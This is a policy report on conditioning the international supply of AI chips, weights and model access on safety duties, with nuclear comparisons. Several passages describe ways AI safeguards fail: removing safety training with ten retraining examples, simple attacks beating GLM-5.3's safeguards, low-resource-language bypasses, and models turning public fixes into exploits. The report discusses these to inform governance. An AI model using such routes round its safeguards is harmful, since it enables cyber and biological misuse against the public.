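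IFP acknowledges that most countries want American technology without depending on America. It suggests placing data centres inside the recipient's borders and using confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. This would help a health ministry that does not want a foreign company reading patient records. It would also make forbidden uses harder for the supplier to notice, so the two sides would have to agree on what the supplier may still see.

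Neither arrangement protects the recipient from a supplier that cuts off access over an unrelated dispute. A built-in licence would create the same risk for chips the recipient had bought. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the recipient were one of those parties, it would be better protected, but the response to a real breach would be slower.

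### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Chips are not used up as reactor fuel is, which weakens the supplier's hold. But compute is easier to account for in one respect, because unused chip-hours, unlike plutonium, cannot be stockpiled. A verifier can therefore finalize the accounts for each month. The owner can still store the trained model, which is also easy to copy.

A more serious difference is that the same kind of training run may be harmless or dangerous. Training a model on biology could help its users design vaccines or pathogens, and both runs would draw power in much the same pattern. Baker and colleagues reply that a condition can apply to the model instead of the electricity. The verifier would establish which model, data and code the operator used, and then test, for example, whether the model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Baker and colleagues accept that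 passing a test shows only that the operator met the rule, and that someone must separately work out whether the rule prevents the harm.

A third problem is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. If the computing needed halved every year, a training run that takes 10²⁵ operations today would need an eighth as many in three years, and 758 H100s could finish it in seven weeks instead of 13 months. But faster chips also bring more ordinary customers over the same TPP threshold, since 334 B200s can match 758 H100s, and sellers then ask the government to raise it, as they did with computers in the 1990s. A regulator may therefore have safety reasons to lower a threshold just when it has commercial reasons to raise it.

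The usual reply is to revise the compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a regular expert panel, and note that the European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The panel could lower the threshold whenever a new model matched an older model's test results using less compute, keeping a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

Revising a condition of supply creates a problem that revising domestic regulation does not, because a country that bought chips under one limit could face a stricter one after delivery. Uranium importers made this complaint when Canada changed its terms in 1977. The supplier and recipient could agree on the review dates and method before the first shipment, so that the recipient would know how the supplier could change the limit, even without knowing what the new limit would be.

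## Could conditions be attached to model weights?

A supplier can count AI chips, locate them and refuse to send more. Model weights are a computer file, so most of these controls stop working once a recipient has a copy.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, which would take 100,000 H100 chips about a month. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, the file is one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a network connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy it in under 15 minutes. Running the model takes only a little more equipment. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the weights, and two standard AI servers contain 16.

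The supplier cannot take the model back either, because a recipient that deletes the file cannot prove that it kept no copy. With nuclear fuel, an inspector can count the returned rods.

It also costs little to retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

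### What survives once the recipient has a copy

The five features of a condition of supply hold up unequally:

| Feature | After the recipient has the weights |
|---|---|
| What is transferred | Easy to define at first, but retraining produces a different file |
| What the recipient promises | Unchanged, as long as the supplier knows who holds the weights |
| Who checks | Inspectors can visit a declared data centre but cannot rule out copies elsewhere |
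| How long the promise lasts | Permanently on paper, though a recipient that wants nothing more has little to lose |
| What happens on breach | The supplier can sue or withhold the next model, but the recipient keeps this one |

The promise survives, but the recipient has less reason to keep it, because a hidden copy is so hard to detect.

Conditions on large-scale use are easier to enforce. Inspectors could find a company offering a forbidden service to millions of people, because it would need thousands of chips and would have to advertise. A small group of hackers would be harder to find because it could operate with 13 chips.

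### Four ways to share a model

Suppose a country's cybersecurity agency wants an advanced model to look for flaws in the software that runs the power grid. It could get one in four ways:

| | Remote access through the developer | Copy run by a licensed host in the country | Weights locked to secured hardware | Open release under a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can monitor | Requests and answers | What the host agrees to report | Which chips run the model, if they send signed reports | Almost nothing |
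| What it can revoke | Access, at once | The licence, but the host must delete the copy | The decryption keys, if they expire | Nothing already downloaded |
| Who can alter the model | The developer, and users if it offers retraining | The developer and the host | Whoever the hardware authorises | Anyone |
| What the recipient gains | Use of the model without buying chips | Data and operations inside its borders | The same, with less need to trust the host's staff | A model that nobody can withdraw |

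With remote access, the developer can spot misuse, improve the safeguards and cut off a customer. But the agency would have to send the grid's software abroad, and the developer could learn the software's weaknesses. The developer could also change or retire the model while the agency was relying on it.

A licensed host could keep the grid's software in the country. The developer would then depend on the host to keep out thieves, supervise its own staff and delete the weights when the licence ended.

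Secured hardware would reduce that dependence. The developer would send encrypted weights that only approved chips could decrypt and run. Confidential computing already provides part of this protection, but chips that enforce limits on use are still years from wide deployment. The protection also has to work every time. A supplier loses control of only one chip if someone defeats its limits on use, but extracting the weights from that chip puts every copy of the model at risk.

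Open release gives the agency the most freedom. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the benefits of letting users keep their data private, adapt the model to a task and rely on a version that the provider cannot change. A licence can forbid harmful uses, and the developer can sue a company that ignores it, but the developer has no practical way to find an anonymous user. The agency would not depend on the model's developer, but it would still need a chip supplier.

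### The American export control on weights

The United States has written one export control specifically for weights. Classification 4E091, part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's official text, explains that anyone can store and send weights with basic equipment, and that further copying would be difficult to stop after even one diversion. It adds that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model could gain "permanent access" to all of the model's capabilities.

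BIS would normally have refused to license such weights for a company based outside the United States and its 18 listed allies. Companies based in those countries needed no licence if they took certain security measures, and they could hold the weights in most other countries. The Polish cloud company in the earlier example would therefore probably not have received a copy, but a German company could have run the same model in Warsaw. Polish customers could have used it over the internet, because the rule put no new limits on remote access. The control also covered weights that foreign developers trained on chips made with American technology.

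Published weights were exempt, much as the IAEA's rules on aid exempt public information. A published model also stayed exempt if users retrained it with up to 2 × 10²⁵ further operations, and sometimes more. Closed models less capable than the best open one were exempt too, because there would be little reason to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free.

Under these exemptions, a developer could have published its weights openly without a licence, even though BIS would probably have refused it a licence to send them to a single Polish hospital. BIS accepted this because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It knew of no open model that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

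The control would also have loosened automatically, because 4E091 would have stopped restricting the export of a closed model's weights once an open model overtook that model. At best, it could have protected closed models' lead over open ones.

The control never applied in practice, because BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026. The replacement rule's new requirements, as Morrison Foerster describes them, concern chips and data centres, not weights.

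### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

A developer can also set conditions without a government rule. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish without human help. It kept the weights and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. This is the company's own count, and someone still has to repair each flaw.

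At least one foreign government body, AISI, tested Mythos Preview, though the July study does not give the terms of access. AISI ranks the model's improvement in hacking ability among the largest it has measured. Under Glasswing, a private company chose who could use the model. A government outside the programme would still benefit from repairs to widely used software, but it could not use the model to look for flaws in software that only its own power grid runs.

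The head start was short, because in August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, but an outside test of the previous version, GLM-5.2, also suggests weak safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

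GLM-5.3 was probably not quite as capable as Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. It came out only about four months after Mythos Preview.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The size of the gap between open and closed models depends on what researchers compare. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general ability index and finds the first publicly available closed model to reach that score. By this method, the best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

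*Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates, which use a different index. AISI tests only hacking, using short tasks and longer simulated attacks on computer networks. It repeated the comparison with newer models and harder simulations in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Source | Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
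| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Some of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have tuned their open models to the public questions, deliberately or not. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance in its July study, so they may be slightly better at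 hacking than its results suggest.

### Is a lead of a few months worth protecting?

Critics consider restriction futile because no single country can impose it. If the United States had barred American companies from publishing weights, Ergo would not have been available to download, but people could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months more advanced.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that restriction can do harm. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer AI chips. A government without such chips can still download a smaller open model and run it on ordinary servers. Gomes expects a government that loses this option to depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers with looser rules and no monitoring for misuse.

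The evidence that restriction merely moves the danger elsewhere is weak. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of AI chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These figures show that people evade restrictions, but not that people would do less harm if there were no restrictions.

Gomes also argues that keeping weights closed does not prevent retraining, because the ten-example attack worked on a closed model through OpenAI's own retraining service. That is true, but a developer that runs the service can screen the training examples and delete the altered model, which it cannot do once the weights are on someone else's computer.

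Supporters of restriction can accept that capabilities will spread and still want to delay it. AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare. If an electricity company needs six weeks to test and install a repair, and attackers will have a comparable model in four months, the company can fix any flaw it finds in roughly the first ten weeks before attackers have that model. The delay helps less against biological misuse, because a country needs far longer to develop and stockpile a vaccine than to repair software.

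Even for software, fixes can help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. So when defenders use a restricted model to find thousands of flaws, they also produce thousands of published fixes that attackers can study with an open model. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical disclosures in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

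The lead therefore helps mainly those who can use the better model, or install the fixes it produces, before an open equivalent arrives. A recipient state without access has the same few months to prepare but fewer means of doing so. Developers could reduce this disadvantage by giving the state's defenders early remote access, which the developers could monitor and withdraw. Some proposals seek control that outlasts the lead by restricting chips instead of weights. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only states with certified AI regulation be allowed to import advanced chips.

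## What bargains have been proposed for sharing AI, and would recipients accept them?

Governments with advanced chips and models have something to offer countries that lack them, at least while their lead lasts. Several researchers have proposed giving these countries computing power, money or access to models in return for regulating AI at home and helping to keep dangerous systems from spreading. The UN and the AI summits have also discussed sharing, but they have not made access conditional on safety obligations.

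### Proposals with explicit duties

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. A group led by the United States and its democratic allies would share the benefits of AI with members that adopted common safety rules and helped enforce export controls.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and adds its own, which would regulate large training runs directly.

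| | O'Keefe | Belfield | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is offered | A choice of model access, help adapting models, reserved computing power, training or cash | Permission to import advanced chips, and help with research and access | Mainly protection from dangerous AI developed elsewhere |
| What is required | National safety rules for frontier AI, and cooperation on export controls | Certified regulation of frontier AI | Audits of any project above a compute threshold |
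| Who checks | International inspectors, other members, and powerful members' intelligence services | The International AI Agency | A network of government AI safety institutes |
| Who decides | Members negotiate the standards and write them into national law | The agency certifies, and exporting countries withhold chips | The network, which could pause a project |

Under Belfield's proposed agreement, Kenya, for example, would need a certified system for regulating frontier AI before it could get the newest chips for a data centre serving its hospitals, even if no Kenyan company could afford to train a frontier model. The duty would cover the whole country, as comprehensive nuclear safeguards do, and not just the chips in the data centre. Belfield would phase in the checks on chips, starting with a serial number and a registry entry for each one, then adding random audits and later limits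 built into the chips.

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, Kenya's duties would depend on the compute threshold. The proposals they reviewed set it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. A single H100 chip could perform 10²¹ operations in about a month, so the lowest threshold would cover many university laboratories, while the highest would affect only large developers.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues compare ways of sharing AI's benefits without settling on one bargain. They suggest that tying access to safety rules could draw countries into international cooperation, though a powerful state could also use the offer to apply pressure. Cash would leave recipients the most freedom but might give them no part in developing AI. Basic digital infrastructure and applications for development carry little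 risk, so donors could start providing them immediately.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It therefore pairs sharing with restraint, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

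### What the UN and the India summit offer

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives likely recipients the same formal standing as suppliers. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the dialogue's chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw participants converging on four points: AI holds promise for development, countries need investment to close the gaps between them, governments must protect human rights and children, and no one can govern AI alone. None of these points makes access to AI depend on meeting a safety duty.

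The omission reflects what governments wanted. In written submissions before the meeting, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to the ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation (2026), had come closer to a bargain by proposing a common framework for testing frontier models and a link between governance and equitable access. The next session, in New York in May 2027, could take up this proposal.

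The UN's plans for building AI capacity resemble IAEA technical cooperation, but without the peaceful-use promise or the safeguards. In a report on voluntary financing, the UN (2025) sorted countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. A country in the lowest tier would get a little local computing power, supplemented by cloud services, and would write a national strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

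The UN has little money of its own to offer. Its Secretary-General warned of "imminent financial collapse" in January 2026 (Franczak and Abrar, 2026, *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*). Regional programmes may move faster. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme met in October to begin delivering their AI 10 Billion Initiative (UNDP, 2026).

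In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of the AI summits held in a developing country. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, praises the summit for making their needs central. The summit's New Delhi Declaration is not a treaty and sets no legal conditions that countries must meet to receive chips or models.

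Before the summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) had proposed a shared public store of open-weight models and datasets in many languages, with safety standards built in from the start. India's PARAM supercomputers could host the first centre. Most of the safety work would fall on whoever built the shared models, and recipients would not have to admit inspectors.

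### Does the nuclear model fit?

O'Keefe and Belfield's reasoning, borrowed from nuclear trade, assumes that suppliers hold a scarce good, that inspectors can detect its misuse, and that recipients want it and losing it would hurt them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison with nuclear trade. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison and partly defends it.

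#### Scarcity

The supply of advanced chips is highly concentrated. Belfield points out that each dual-use item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. O'Keefe put the share of the chip supply chain's value held by the United States and its allies at more than 90 per cent in 2024.

AI Frontiers replies that dominance by a few companies does not make their products indispensable. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent, because smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

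These objections show that the lead will shrink, but it could still be useful now. Nuclear suppliers also lost customers, some to rival suppliers and others because they built their own plants. The two cases differ in how long suppliers can expect their advantage to last. Belfield accepts that the case for controlling chips would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough, or if developers could spread a training run over many small sites.

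#### Demand

Governments' interest in AI has grown quickly. By the count of Bangladesh's foreign minister, five delegations raised AI at the UN four years ago and 128 did in 2026 (*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, Reuters via Dunya News, 2026).

But many of these governments may not need what the chip suppliers control. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found documented benefits already from applications built for specific tasks in health and agriculture. AI Frontiers argues that open models only slightly behind the best may be good enough for most businesses and even for core military work. A government that can download such a model has little reason to accept conditions in exchange for a better one.

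O'Keefe's list of benefits partly answers this, since a country with no use for advanced chips may still want training or cash. But somebody has to fund those, whereas exporters profit from selling chips. Chips alone therefore give the most leverage over countries building large data centres, such as Malaysia and the UAE, and the least over the poorest countries.

#### Detection

Inspectors need a definition of misuse as well as tools to detect it. According to AI Frontiers, a single nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, but AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves, so no single step shows that a country has gone too far.

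Rules can set a limit on a continuous scale, as nuclear suppliers do when they cap enrichment at 20 per cent. That limit works because physics determines how close 20 per cent is to weapons grade. Nobody has a comparable basis for setting limits on AI, and the thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ by a factor of 10,000.

Testing models directly would be more precise, but the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and that Britain's AISI does not think tests can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model probably can't help anyone make a pathogen if it can't answer hard questions about pathogens, but that a model that can answer them may still give little help to a novice in a laboratory.

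The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal to recipients. Other proposals in the review call for developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. If no test can supply that evidence, an inspectorate could refuse approval indefinitely. O'Keefe would limit this problem by leaving any model without dangerous capabilities to national governments. That would spare most developers, but someone would still have to judge the difficult cases.

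#### Withdrawal

Under Chips for Peace, a country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. That threat works only if the members control something that nobody else will sell, and China is already competing for the same countries. Its World AI Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 signatories (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*).

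O'Keefe also recognises that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep any chips and weights it had received. The benefits would have to be useful to recipients yet "robust to their defection". Remote access comes closest to meeting both requirements, because the supplier can end it immediately.

Recipients also fear that suppliers will cut off access. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, the network of think tanks that advises the G7, warns that a few providers can withdraw access and calls for binding access rights and continuity clauses. If recipients had an unlimited right to continued supply, the supplier could not threaten to cut them off for breaking the safety rules. But a contract could guarantee supply unless an international body found a breach, a condition much like that of the IAEA's fuel bank. The supplier could then still penalize safety breaches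 but could not cut off access over a trade dispute.

The four premises therefore hold best for large clusters of new chips and for remote access to the best models, and hardly at all for weights a recipient already has.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it also shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes that a rival will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

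AI Frontiers favors copying bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Aviation also has conditions, since a government can refuse landing rights to airlines from a country with poor safety oversight. Refusal harms that country even though it can buy aircraft freely. The nuclear model is one way to attach safety duties to access, but aviation suggests that such duties can work without a scarce ingredient if members control entry to a market.

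### When the thing shared is itself a safety measure

Suppliers can also share ways to make a dangerous technology safer. In a 2024 study that Hatz summarises, Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States helped the Soviet Union, Russia and China make their nuclear weapons and materials safer, and when it failed to. These rivals already had nuclear weapons, so withholding help would not have disarmed them.

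Ding explains this by how complex the technology is and how far the two sides trust each other. A guard can learn from a manual how to lock a storeroom more securely. A permissive action link, the coded lock that stops anyone from arming a warhead without authorisation, is much harder to share. Engineers who help another country fit one may reveal how their own locks work, and the recipient may have to reveal how it builds its warheads. Rivals that distrust each other can therefore share simple measures, but complex ones need close technical cooperation, which distrust prevents.

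The same distinction applies to AI. The developers of a published method for testing models lose nothing when others use it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* considers treating safety as a good that is available to all and that one country can use without leaving less for others. Attaching conditions to such a method would only slow its spread. Helping a rival install a shutdown system in its most advanced model is more like sharing a permissive action link, because each side would see details that the other wants to keep secret.

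Some safety tools are themselves dangerous. Questions that test whether a model can help make a pathogen may teach the reader something about making one, and a detailed description of a filter may help people evade it. A supplier could reasonably require the recipient to keep such tools confidential.

Recipients also have safety knowledge to offer. The UN's scientific panel found that users can more easily bypass a model's protections in some languages with little training data, and that native speakers can help countries develop their own tests. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa, its American developer needs Hausa speakers to find the flaw. Attackers anywhere could exploit that flaw with a translation tool, so fixing it also makes the developer's own country safer. This exchange gives recipients some leverage, which they lack when they ask for chips.

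### Would recipients accept Chips for Peace?

O'Keefe's plan is the most complete of these bargains and the most generous to recipients. Earlier cases suggested five reasons states accept conditions: equal rules, a say in writing them, a neutral inspector, dependable supply and a benefit they want.

Every member, including the United States, would have to regulate frontier AI, but members would have unequal power to enforce the rules. The United States could expel Kenya from the group and cut off its chips, while Kenya could not do the same to the United States. American compliance is also doubtful. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax", according to Dunya News. If the leading supplier does not regulate its own developers, recipients will have good reason to call the rules unequal.

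O'Keefe wants recipients to be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what benefits to share, and well represented from the start in shaping the whole package. This is close to what recipients ask for. At the Security Council that month, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating. Okolo and Raji (2026), the latter a Nigerian lawyer, also call for meaningful participation and a redistribution of resources.

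However, O'Keefe also suggests that the group could start much like CoCom, the Cold War committee in which exporters agreed what to withhold. Recipients would then join a system whose export rules already existed, as buyers of nuclear technology did with the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Joining late could give them much less say over those rules than the promise of representation implies.

Recipients are more likely to accept the inspectors, because international staff and other members would do the formal checking, as many states have accepted in nuclear and chemical inspections. But O'Keefe also expects powerful members to use their own intelligence services and law enforcement, including outside their borders. A recipient might accept the agency's inspections but object to evidence from the CIA.

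The plan is weakest on dependable supply. O'Keefe explains how members would lose access but doesn't guarantee that members who comply would keep it. Much American advice would make a cautious government more worried. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends safeguards to keep Saudi Arabia and the UAE from overtaking the United States in computing power. It also suggests promoting finished AI applications abroad, partly to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute". A recipient could fairly conclude that the supplier wanted it to remain dependent.

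The National (2026), a UAE newspaper, makes a similar complaint about finished products. It warns that exported AI that works badly for local languages or darker skin could turn people in developing countries into consumers of technology that does not serve them. The UAE is a major buyer of American chips, so this worry extends beyond the countries that suppliers have left out.

The benefits themselves should be attractive, because each country could choose what it needed, but recipients will want to see them delivered first. The South Centre, in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), asks for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress. One reason for this caution, according to Wiaterek and Snoeij's *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), is that countries supplying genetic resources for research under international health agreements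 have usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. O'Keefe concedes that some in the Global South think programmes like the IAEA's have also fallen short.

Willingness to accept these bargains would probably differ by country. A poor country with no frontier developers would give up little by regulating them, so it might join for the training or the cash. Its signature would be weak evidence that it thought the rules fair. Countries that depend on American chips might join to protect their supply. Israel and Qatar entered an American-led framework on AI within 48 hours in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).

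India would be harder to satisfy. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe it as the largest open market for the big technology companies and the second-largest for OpenAI, and think it could demand both access to the best models and the means to build its own. Chips for Peace could provide the access, but helping India build its own models would conflict with O'Keefe's aim of giving recipients nothing they could use against the agreement after leaving it. In the 1980s India accepted an American supercomputer under guard while building one that no supplier could control, and it would have good reason to do the same with AI.
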